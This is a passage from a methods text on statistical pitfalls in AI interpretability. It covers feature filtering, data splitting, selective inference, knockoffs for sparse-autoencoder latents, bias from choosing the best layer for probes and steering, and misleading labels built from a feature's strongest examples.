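A filter that uses only the activations need not bias a later test. For example, a researcher might drop latents that almost never fire, without looking at the sentiment labels. If a remaining latent is unrelated to sentiment, this filtering doesn't make it more likely to match the labels by chance. A permutation test on that latent therefore keeps its stated false positive rate, and the correction for multiple tests needs to cover only the remaining latents.

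The filter must ignore the labels completely, which is easy to get wrong. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that choosing voxels by their summed response to two conditions, although it looks neutral, can bias a later test of the difference between the conditions if one has more data. For example, suppose a filter adds each latent's average activation on 900 favourable reviews to its average on 100 unfavourable ones. The second average is noisier, so the filter tends to select latents whose activation on the unfavourable reviews is high by chance. Averaging over all 1,000 reviews together avoids this problem. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, recommend a similar pooled average, called the flattened average, for choosing time windows in recordings of electrical and magnetic brain activity.

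| Filter | Later claim | Does the filter bias the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop latents that almost never fire | A latent tracks sentiment | No |
| Keep latents with the highest average over all reviews | A latent tracks sentiment | No |
| Keep latents with the highest sum of the two class averages | A latent tracks sentiment | Yes, if the classes differ in size |
| Keep latents that differ most between the classes | A latent tracks sentiment | Yes |
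| Drop latents with low auto-interpretability scores | The latents are interpretable | Yes |

Even an unbiased filter changes which latents the result describes. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, started with 32,768 latents from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This filter doesn't use the labels, and it reduces the number of tests by a factor of 64. But any percentage calculated from the remaining latents applies only to the most active 1.6% of the dictionary. Rare latents, which may respond to something very specific, were unlikely to be included.

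### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to choose features on one part of the data and measure them on another. In the pure-noise example, the researcher could choose ten units on the first 300 sentences and test them on 300 new ones. The Bonferroni correction would then cover only ten tests, so the threshold would fall from a correlation of 0.26 to about 0.16. Each unit's new correlation would also be an unbiased estimate. But reporting only the best of the ten reintroduces selection bias, since the best of ten noise units typically has a correlation of about 0.11.

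The part of the data used to choose features must be independent of the part used to measure them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues separated odd and even scanning runs because successive images within a run resemble each other. With text, sentences from the same review should go in the same part, as should prompts made from the same template, because otherwise the second part partly repeats the first.

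Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, chooses features on four of them, measures on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for measurement. The researcher has to choose the features again in each round. Choosing them once from all the data and cross-validating only the classifier repeats the mistake in the object-judgement demonstration.

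A split shows only that a result carries over to data of the kind that was held out. In the fMRI debate, Vul and colleagues first recommended splitting by scanning run, then acknowledged that claims about people in general might require splitting by person. Similarly, holding out prompts can show that a latent behaves the same way on new prompts, but another SAE trained on the same model may not contain that latent.

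Some recent interpretability work labels features by whether they have been retested on separate data. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), physicists ranked latents by their association with a concept on one set of data and tested them again on another. They call a latent a "candidate" after the first step and "validated" only if it passes the second and a comparison with matched controls. They call it "causal" only if it also passes intervention tests.

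Splitting the data reduces statistical power because each step uses less of it. With language models, this matters mainly when labelled examples are rare, such as when the behaviour under study appears in only a few dozen transcripts.

### Selective inference

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also suggested keeping all the data together and calculating how the selection had affected the result. They wrote in 2009 that suitable methods did not yet exist. Statisticians have since developed several, under the name selective inference.

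An ordinary p-value compares a result with everything chance could have produced, while a selective p-value compares it only with the chance results that would have led the researcher to pick the same feature. Suppose a researcher reports a latent only if its test statistic is beyond ±1.96, the usual 5% cutoff, and the latent scores 2.5. The ordinary p-value is 0.012. Noise passes the cutoff 5% of the time, so the selective p-value is 0.012 / 0.05, or about 0.25. This means that if only noise were present, about a quarter of the latents that passed the cutoff would score at least as far from zero as this one.

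The same reasoning applies to the top feature in a ranking. If the features are independent, the top feature's selective p-value is its ordinary p-value divided by the runner-up's, so it counts as evidence only if its ordinary p-value is much smaller than the runner-up's. In the pure-noise example, typical p-values for the top two units are 0.00006 and 0.00016, which gives a selective p-value of 0.38.

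Ichiro Takeuchi and colleagues extended selective inference to neural networks. In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023), Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi treated the highlighted region of an attribution map as a hypothesis that the network had selected. They asked whether its pixels really differ from a reference, such as the rest of the image, or whether the network had picked out noise.

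Their method changes the image along a single line, so that only the difference under test varies, and finds every stretch of the line where the network would highlight the same region. It can find these stretches because many networks are piecewise linear. If the pixel noise is normally distributed, as the method assumes, the difference under the null hypothesis follows a normal distribution truncated to those stretches. The p-value is the probability under that distribution of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed. A small p-value would show that the image contains something in that region, but not that the network used it to reach its answer.

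Selective inference also needs a selection rule that researchers can write down, so it cannot correct for someone looking through fifty plots and picking one that appeals to them.

### Model-X knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial decoys that compete with the real features. Enkhbayar was the first to use them on SAE latents, with 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active latents. The procedure has four steps:

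1. Create a decoy for each latent without looking at the labels. Swapping any latent with its decoy must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and decoys unchanged.
2. Fit one classifier that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
3. For each latent, calculate W, the absolute weight of the latent minus the absolute weight of its decoy.
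4. Select every latent whose W is at least τ.

The threshold τ depends on the acceptable false discovery rate q:

τ = the smallest t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If no latent has W ≥ t, the denominator is 1. The formula works because a latent that adds nothing is as likely to score below its decoy as above it. The number of latents with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many useless latents have W ≥ t. Unlike the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, this method does not require a p-value for each latent, and it allows for correlations between latents.

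With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar obtained τ = 0.158 and selected 129 of the 512 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had W at or below −0.158, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1. If the assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false on average.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the highly active latents carry information about sentiment and that 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because the procedure limits false positives among the latents it selects but doesn't limit how many informative latents it misses. Some unselected latents may have effects too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences. Others may be redundant. The test measures whether a latent adds information that the other latents lack, so two latents that track sentiment equally well and always fire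 together could both go unselected. Of the 383 unselected latents, 203 scored higher than their decoys, which is slightly more than expected from noise alone.

Enkhbayar also misreads the latents with the most negative W as actively misleading. The method relies on useless latents scoring below their decoys, and so getting a negative W, about half the time.

Enkhbayar's evidence for a clear separation is circular because it compares latents on W, the same measure used to select them. The selected latents have an average W of 0.363, which is 5.4 times the average absolute W of the others, and Enkhbayar calls a ratio of two or three meaningful. But if all 512 values were normally distributed noise around zero, the average of the top quarter would still be about twice the average absolute value of the rest. The observed ratio is larger, so there is probably some signal, though 5.4 overstates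 it. The reported classifier accuracy of 77.4% was also measured on the training sentences.

The guarantee on the 129 selected latents is weaker than it sounds. Enkhbayar generated the decoys from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the latents, but SAE latents are far from normally distributed. Most are zero on most inputs and never negative, whereas a normal decoy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. One of the top ten latents fired on only 5% of inputs. Swapping such a latent with its decoy would be easy to notice, so the condition in the first step fails, and a useless latent may no longer have an even chance of losing to its decoy. Enkhbayar mentions this approximation in the abstract, but says in the list of contributions that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality.

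The error could be small in practice. To check, a researcher could invent labels that depend on, say, 50 known latents, run the procedure, and count how many other latents it selects. Repeating the procedure with different random decoys would also help, since Enkhbayar used a single random seed and another would give a somewhat different list.

### Whether an intervention can replace a statistical check

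Everything so far concerns whether a feature's activity correlates with something else. Many researchers also want to know what happens when they change the feature, for example by ablating it (setting its activation to zero) or by steering (adding some of its direction to the model's activations). In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen asked how much the scores used to find features reveal about the effects of these interventions.

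In general, correlations measured on natural text reveal very little about what an intervention will do. If two activations are always equal on natural text but the network's output depends only on the second, the first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does nothing. No amount of natural text could reveal this, because the two activations never differ on it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, unless something rules out such cases, correlations, rank tests and probe weights cannot determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect when the intervention moves activations in a direction that natural prompts do not.

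They propose estimating the effect from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. For an intervention that changes the activations H by Δ(H), the estimate is the average over prompts of

Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where F is the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and ∇F is its gradient.

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with a linear probe on four language models and up to eleven tasks, including capital cities and simple addition. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. For steering, the median gradient estimate was only 3% to 5% of the size the probe implied, and the results of small steering experiments closely matched the gradients. For ablations that had any effect, the gradients predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

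The second range is worse than guessing, mostly because the probe read only the last token of each prompt, and many of the latents fired only on earlier tokens. The probe predicted no change for those latents, which counted as a wrong answer. The gradient estimate holds for small changes, but it failed for most latents when the team steered them at five times their maximum activation.

One example uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues disclose that they picked this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to do better, so it illustrates the idea but adds no evidence for it.

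Intervening without statistics is reasonable for a claim about one prompt, because a network without random steps gives the same output every time and the effect is exact. For a claim about prompts in general, the average effect still depends on which prompts the researcher used. A researcher who ablates 16,384 latents on 50 prompts and reports the largest effect has selected on noise, as Vul's respondents did. That researcher needs to measure the effect again on new prompts and correct for having run 16,384 tests.

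Interventions also need controls, since removing almost anything from a network changes its output a little. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) gives an example. The team trained SAEs on two Pythia models, matched latents with the kinds of next token they were associated with, and tested ablations, using a separate part of the data for each step. A latent passed the ablation test if removing it harmed predictions of its matched kind of token significantly more than other predictions.

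Of 405 latents strongly associated with a token, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents matched for activity. About 2.5% would pass the cutoff by chance, so chance cannot explain the 45%. But more than half failed despite their strong association. Some may have no specific effect. Others may have an effect that is too small to detect, or that another latent compensates for when they are removed.

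## Choosing which layer to show

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer holds the property they are looking for, so they usually train a separate probe on every layer, often at several token positions, such as the end of the question and the end of the answer, and show the best result. For steering, they compute a direction at every layer and keep the one that changes the output most. The best score is partly luck, as in any circular analysis. Even an accurate score can look too impressive if the figure compares it only with guessing.

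### The best of 160 coin flips

Training one probe for each combination of 32 layers and five token positions gives 160 probes. Suppose none of them has learned anything, and each guesses at random between two equally likely labels on a test set of 200 items. A single probe's accuracy then has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The largest of 160 independent scores is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the best probe would score about 59%.

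If that probe had been the only one tested, its p-value would be about 0.004. A probe chosen in advance needs an accuracy of about 56% to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, but the best of 160 needs about 62%. Enlarging the test set to 2,000 items lowers the expected best accuracy to 53%, which helps more than testing fewer probes, since halving their number lowers it by less than one point.

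Real probes are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes make similar mistakes. If every block of four neighbouring layers produced identical predictions, there would be only 40 different scores, and the expected best score would be about 58%. If all 32 layers produced identical predictions, only the five positions would differ, and the expected best score would be 54%. Real networks fall between independent and identical layers, and a researcher can't work out where from the number of layers alone.

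Luck can also create a peak when the signal is real. If all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best one would score about 86% on 200 items, and a reader might conclude that the network represents the property specifically in that layer. Picking the best layer does little harm when it is far ahead of the others, because it would score highest on almost any test set.

### A permutation test on the maximum

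A permutation test takes account of the correlation between layers without anyone having to model it. It resembles the test that records the largest cluster in each reshuffled brain map:

1. Train all 160 probes and record the best accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffled order for every layer and position.
3. Retrain all the probes on the shuffled labels and record the best accuracy again.
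4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 1,000 times.
5. Accept the original best accuracy only if it is higher than 95% of the recorded ones.

Because every layer gets the same shuffled labels, similar layers still produce similar scores, and the recorded maxima reflect this similarity. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on imaging the brain's nerve fibres, explains that the test controls the family-wise error rate because there is at least one false positive exactly when the largest value passes the cutoff. The same cutoff applies to every layer, so a researcher can draw it as a line across the whole curve. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how to get a corrected p-value for each location from the same maxima.

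Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, ran this test on Mistral-7B, an open language model. Each of its 32 layers has 32 attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens. For each of the 1,024 heads, Robbani measured whether demographic groups with similar activations also gave similar answers in real opinion surveys. Robbani did this for six pairs of attributes, such as age and political party. Shuffling the groups gave a cutoff for the best head's correlation of between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the pair. The best head's real correlation exceeded the cutoff for all six pairs.

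The maxima passed the test but were still too high. When Robbani selected the best head on one part of the data and scored it on another, its correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63 for age and party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for race and religion.

Robbani also looked for layers that affect the model's answers by replacing one group's activations with another's, one layer at a time. For race and political ideology, layer 11 gave a p-value of 0.002. This needed no correction for the 32 layers because Robbani had already chosen layer 11 in the earlier analysis. When the layer was treated as selected for being the best of the 32, its corrected p-value was 0.066. A Bonferroni correction would give about the same value, so accounting for the correlation between layers barely reduced the correction.

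The test's result also depends on which observations the researcher treats as independent. Robbani used 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each. Treating all 240 items as independent made the best layer significant for four of the six attribute pairs, but averaging over the questions first made it significant for none.

Another way to avoid the correction is to choose a single statistic beforehand. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, combines its measurements into one statistic chosen in advance.

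### Choosing the layer on other data

The permutation test shows whether any layer does better than chance. A researcher can find out how well the chosen layer works by choosing it on one part of the data and measuring its accuracy on another. The accuracy of the best coin-flipping probe would then drop from 59% to about 50%.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested a probe that read a small Qwen model's activations at the end of a programming task and predicted whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. Each of 50 rounds used cross-validation on four fifths of the 444 tasks to choose one of the model's last eight layers, then scored the probe on the remaining tasks. The average AUROC was 0.881. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative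 one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The highest-scoring layer varied. Layer 30 scored highest 16 times, layer 29 did so 13 times and layer 33 did so 8 times, and each of the other five did so at least twice. The eight layers' cross-validated scores differed by at most 0.005. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the last eight layers together, but not a caption that places code correctness in layer 30.

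Choosing a layer on the test data can inflate its score by widely varying amounts. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied networks trained on EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Across 36 comparisons, the best layer on the test data scored 0.034 higher on average than the layer chosen on separate validation data, and up to 0.191 higher. In nine of the comparisons, the intermediate layer chosen on the test data appeared to beat the last layer, but the one chosen on the validation data did worse than the last layer.

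Part of this result follows from the method, because the last layer is one of the candidates and the best layer on the test data can therefore never score below it. Inflation also doesn't explain the whole difference. In one case, an advantage of 0.006 over the last layer became a deficit of 0.139, but that benchmark had only four people in its test set, and the layer that suited the validation subjects probably did not suit them.

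Studies of language models have found smaller effects. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and reports that choosing the layer on the test data added between 0.001 and 0.019 to the accuracy, depending on the task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) measured a correlation at each layer and reports that each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Luck in choosing the layer is therefore mainly a danger when the test set is small or comes from a few people. It probably explains only a small part of most published probing scores for language models, and a weak baseline can explain much more.

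### Three experiments with randomized networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments, each comparing every layer of a trained network with the same layer in 100 randomized networks.

The first used BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The team averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the sentence was favourable. Every probe did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomized networks. A shortage of randomized networks doesn't explain this, since the 100 they used allowed a p-value as low as 1/101. The probes' advantage over the randomized networks grew in the later layers, and a larger set of sentences might have confirmed it.

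In the second experiment, the probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the randomized networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common tag. The team warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, since they have plenty of it, though no more than random layers pass on.

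The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, when given their names. This time, the team kept the learned embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings had an R² of about 0.45, the 45% of the variation mentioned earlier. Passing the embeddings through randomized layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the randomized ones, and in the final layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the randomized scores.

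A gap of many standard deviations rules out chance but can still be modest, because randomized networks that share the same embeddings score nearly the same as one another. The experiment supports the claim that the trained layers add some geographic information, or at least keep it easier to read than randomized layers do, but most of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings.

Randomized networks score well because their layers stretch and mix each word's embedding without erasing the word's identity. A probe that reads hundreds of activations can therefore learn to match individual words to labels. This is usually enough to tag "the" as an article and "table" as a noun, but not to tag "record", which is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The trained middle layers may have their advantage on words like "record".

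A network with random weights can also reproduce the shape of a trained network's layer curve. In one network that Jeon and colleagues built, an early layer scored 0.202 higher than the last layer at classifying which movement a person was imagining. The peak remained when they chose the layer using validation data. However, an untrained copy had a similar curve, so the peak came from the architecture, not from training.

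A single untrained copy is not a very precise baseline. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

### Plotting the whole curve

A better figure shows the score at every layer, with a shaded band for the scores of the randomized networks. In the place-name experiment, the band would fall from 0.45 to about 0.38, with a widening gap between it and the trained network's curve above. The figure would show how much information was in the input, how much random layers preserve and how much the trained layers add, none of which is visible in a single bar for the best layer.

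The band needs to be corrected for the number of layers. If it covers 95% of the randomized scores at each layer separately, a network that has learned nothing has more than a 5% chance of scoring outside it at one or more of 32 layers. To correct for this, the researcher can measure how many standard deviations each randomized network rises above the average at its most extreme layer. The researcher then sets the band's upper edge high enough that 95% of these largest rises fall below it.

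A full curve also shows whether there is a distinct peak or a plateau. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) plots the accuracy of probes that predict whether a model will answer "True" or "False". Accuracy peaks around layer 14 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and around layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) adds a 95% confidence interval for the peak layer, which shows when several layers are about equally good.

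Even with a band, the curve doesn't show where the network computes the property. A high score in layer 20 may come from information that layer 12 added and the layers in between passed along. A rise from one layer to the next shows only that the property became easier to decode with the probe.

### How recent papers chose a layer

Most recent papers on detecting lies and deception choose the layer without using the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tests all 32 layers of a Llama model. For detection, it uses the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. For steering, it uses the block of five layers where adding the direction most changed the model's judgement of a transcript.

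| Behaviour | Detection layer | AUROC in cross-validation | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the best layers for steering came well before the best layer for detection. A figure of the best detection layer is therefore a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

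Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the model represents simpler properties, such as deception in their training data, in earlier layers. Their selection of layer 12 for deception is weak evidence for this, because the AUROC was at least 0.996 in every layer from 11 to 20 and their rule picks the earliest of tied layers. A more informative result is that the AUROC had nearly reached its maximum by layer 11. The best deception probe reached only 0.706 on a set of role-playing scenarios, so the near-perfect score did not carry over to all new data.

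In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) also used the earliest layer with the best validation score. They tested lie detectors from earlier papers on an 80-layer Llama model while it played characters such as a flat-earther. For two of the detectors, the rule selected layers 4 and 5. The team thought this would put those detectors at a disadvantage, so it chose layers 22 and 36 instead, based on a separate set of deceptive role-play.

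At the new layers, the first detector had an AUROC of 0.862. The second had an AUROC of 0.196, so it usually scored false answers as more truthful than true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues also report results for layers 4 and 5, so readers can check how much the exception mattered.

Some researchers try only a few layers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) chose layer 20 for its deception probes after preliminary experiments with layers 20, 25 and 31. Trying only three layers reduces the chance that one stands out by luck, but it can miss a better layer.

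Steering results can depend heavily on the layer. A common rule of thumb is to steer the middle layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to change the answer "London" to "Paris" in two small models, and steering the middle layer had no effect in either. Steering worked at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and at layer 13 in OLMo-2-1B.

Billa had chosen those layers by applying the model's final output step to each layer's activations and checking how often the right answer already ranked first. This method doesn't use the steering results, so it avoids picking a layer because steering happened to work there. Across five kinds of prompt and 26 layers, the correlation between this measure and the effect of steering was 0.78. Part of that agreement is because both tend to increase with depth, and after Billa controlled for depth, the correlation was 0.51.

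The best layer also differs between models. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for steering refusals was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. Researchers therefore usually run a new sweep for each model. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tests every layer, keeps the one where steering works about equally well in both directions, and plots the sweep for three of its models.

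A steering sweep often varies the strength of the intervention as well as the layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first compares all the layers at two strengths, then tries nine neighbouring layers at nine strengths each, including zero. It scores each layer by its best result in either direction. A layer could easily score well by chance this way, but the search uses a validation set, so new data can still give a fair estimate for the chosen layer.

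Using several layers makes the result less dependent on one lucky score. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers emotions at three of a model's 80 layers to avoid relying on "one lucky spike". It selects the layers where probe accuracy rises fastest, but a rise is the difference between two noisy scores, so it can easily be noisier than either.

*Where to Steer* (2026) trains a second network to predict which layer to steer for each prompt, rather than assuming that one layer is best for all of them. If the best layer varies by prompt, the layer where an averaged curve peaks may be the wrong one to steer for many prompts.

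## Describing a feature from its strongest examples

To work out what a neuron or latent responds to, researchers usually list the ten or twenty texts that activate it most strongly and summarize them in a short label. Such a list can look coherent even for a random direction, and it omits weaker activations.

### How a feature page comes about

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, describe the data behind Neuronpedia's pages for the latents of Gemma 2. A page comes about roughly like this:

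1. Run the model and the SAE on 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens.
2. Record the latent's activation at every token.
3. Rank the excerpts by their highest activation.
4. Ask a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, what the top excerpts have in common.
5. Print its answer as the label, above excerpts with the active words shaded.

Neuronpedia also offers excerpts from lower activation levels, but the label comes from the top ones.

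In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 from the texts that activated each one most. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, meaning the label accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on its strongest texts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the same method to SAE latents. They took one fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, kept the 20 that activated a latent most, and showed five of those to GPT-4, so each label was based on 0.01% of the fragments.

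In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a language model described each feature from at most ten excerpts of up to 71 tokens each, less than 0.002% of the text's roughly 37 million tokens.

Strong examples are a good place to start because a pattern is usually clearest where the activation is strongest. Bau Lab's teaching page *Automated Interpretability* reports that they also led to better labels than random examples did. Readers go wrong when they take the label as a description of everything the feature does. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) avoids this overstatement by calling its labels "brief interpretability anchors, not … definitive names".

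### An interpretability illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how far a list of strong examples can mislead. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, random Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from online novels. BERT places a special marker at the start of every sentence. The team represented each sentence by the marker's 768 activations in the final layer and treated each of the 768 as a neuron.

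The sentences that most activated neuron 221 would have supported a confident label in each of three datasets, but the three labels would have had nothing in common. The top ten Quora sentences, only 0.006% of the 164,246 in the collection, asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the Wikipedia question-answering passages, the top sentences described historical events and opened with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

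To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, ranked by a random weighted sum of all 768 activations. The remaining sets contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the team had chosen them.

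| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining them. But they found patterns no more often for neurons than for random directions, so a coherent top ten is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals, about 61% to 91% for neurons and 66% to 91% for random directions, leave room for a moderate difference between the two. The interval for random sentences, about 5% to 31%, is well below both.

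Across the four collections, each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns. Neuron 221 was therefore not an unlucky pick.

Bolukbasi and colleagues still found evidence that some directions in BERT have a stable meaning. They sorted the sentences of each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs changed steadily in all four collections, but chance would produce far fewer. A top-ten list from one collection is a poor way to find the directions with a stable meaning.

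### Why the strongest examples resemble one another

A direction with no particular meaning can produce a coherent list of strongest examples. Suppose a toy network has only two neurons, and texts on the same topic have similar activations. Two collections of texts each cover three topics, with 100 texts per topic. Each text's activations lie within 0.1 of the values given for its topic below. The direction, chosen at random, is 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second.

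| Collection | Topic | First neuron | Second neuron | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Questions | Mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Questions | Jobs | −2 | −1 | −2.0 |
| Encyclopedia | Battles | 2 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Encyclopedia | Geography | −1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Encyclopedia | Sport | −2 | −2 | −2.8 |

In a set of questions, the ten texts that most activate one neuron are all about songs. In a set of encyclopedia texts, the top ten are all about battles. A random direction gives equally tidy lists, one about mathematics and one about geography. For any direction, some cluster of similar texts lies furthest along it and fills the list. "Songs" accurately describes the neuron's top ten questions, but it is a bad description of the neuron, which is more active for battles than for mathematics.

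BERT's activations have both properties the example needs. A simple classifier identified which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, so the collections occupy different regions. The team also compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in the whole collection. These similarities matched better for directions where annotators had found a pattern than for the others (p = 0.0004), although the overlap was small for both groups.

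Outliers add to the repetition. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. Someone browsing those neurons one page at a time might not notice that the same few sentences recurred. Outliers explain only part of the effect, because it persisted when the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

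Some patterns also depend a good deal on the annotator. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

### When weaker activations don't fit the label

A label can also be wrong within a single collection of texts if it fits the strongest examples but not the many others that activate the feature less. Cunningham and colleagues published labels for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, rather than picking the best. One label described a latent that fired on the number 5 and, at moderate to low strength, on personal names and some nouns. If GPT-4 had seen only the number 5, its label would have left out the names.

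To score a latent's label, Cunningham and colleagues gave the label to GPT-3.5, which predicted the latent's activation at each token of ten new fragments. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Five of the fragments were among those that activated the latent most strongly, and five were random. This mixture makes the task easier because the strong fragments stand out. The scores fell significantly when the team used only random fragments.

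The labels don't account for all of the fall in scores. Ten fragments of 64 tokens contain only 640 tokens, and a latent that rarely fires may have almost no activity there to predict. The comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute scores. Even on random fragments, the learned latents consistently outscored neurons, random directions and two standard ways of finding directions in data, especially in the early layers. Strong examples had inflated the scores without creating the SAE's advantage. This is more encouraging than the BERT result, where neurons and random directions were about equal.

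*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of also showing weaker examples to the model that writes the labels. For each of more than 500 latents from Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label from 40 excerpts, then used the label to judge which of 200 texts activated the latent. Half of the texts activated it, with ten from each tenth of the activation range.

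Median accuracy was 0.72 for labels based on the strongest excerpts and 0.74 for labels based on the whole range. When the judge had to recognize the exact words that activated the latent, the medians were 0.73 and 0.77. These gains are modest, but the choice can matter much more for a single latent. One latent was labeled from its strongest excerpts as being about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. The wider sample also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Accuracy on whole texts was 0.74 with the label from the strongest excerpts and 0.93 with the label from the wider sample.

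Including weak examples can also make a label worse. Another latent responded mainly to food, often leftovers, and the label from its strongest excerpts had an accuracy of 0.89. Given excerpts from the whole activation range, the language model missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from strong excerpts were generally better at ruling out texts that do not activate the latent, but worse at recognizing texts that activate it weakly, which a test on strongly activating texts alone would not detect.

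Averages can also hide latents that respond to several things. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the label for such a latent depends on which of them dominates its strongest examples. Its method samples excerpts from the whole activation range and groups them by the components that caused the latent to fire, so that each group can have its own description.

### When a latent misses texts that fit its label

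Every text on a feature page activates the feature, so the page cannot show where the feature fails to fire. Suppose 1,000 texts in a collection mention watermelons, and a feature fires on 100 of them and on no other texts. "Watermelons" would accurately describe every example on the feature's page, but a search that used the feature to find texts about watermelons would miss 90% of them.

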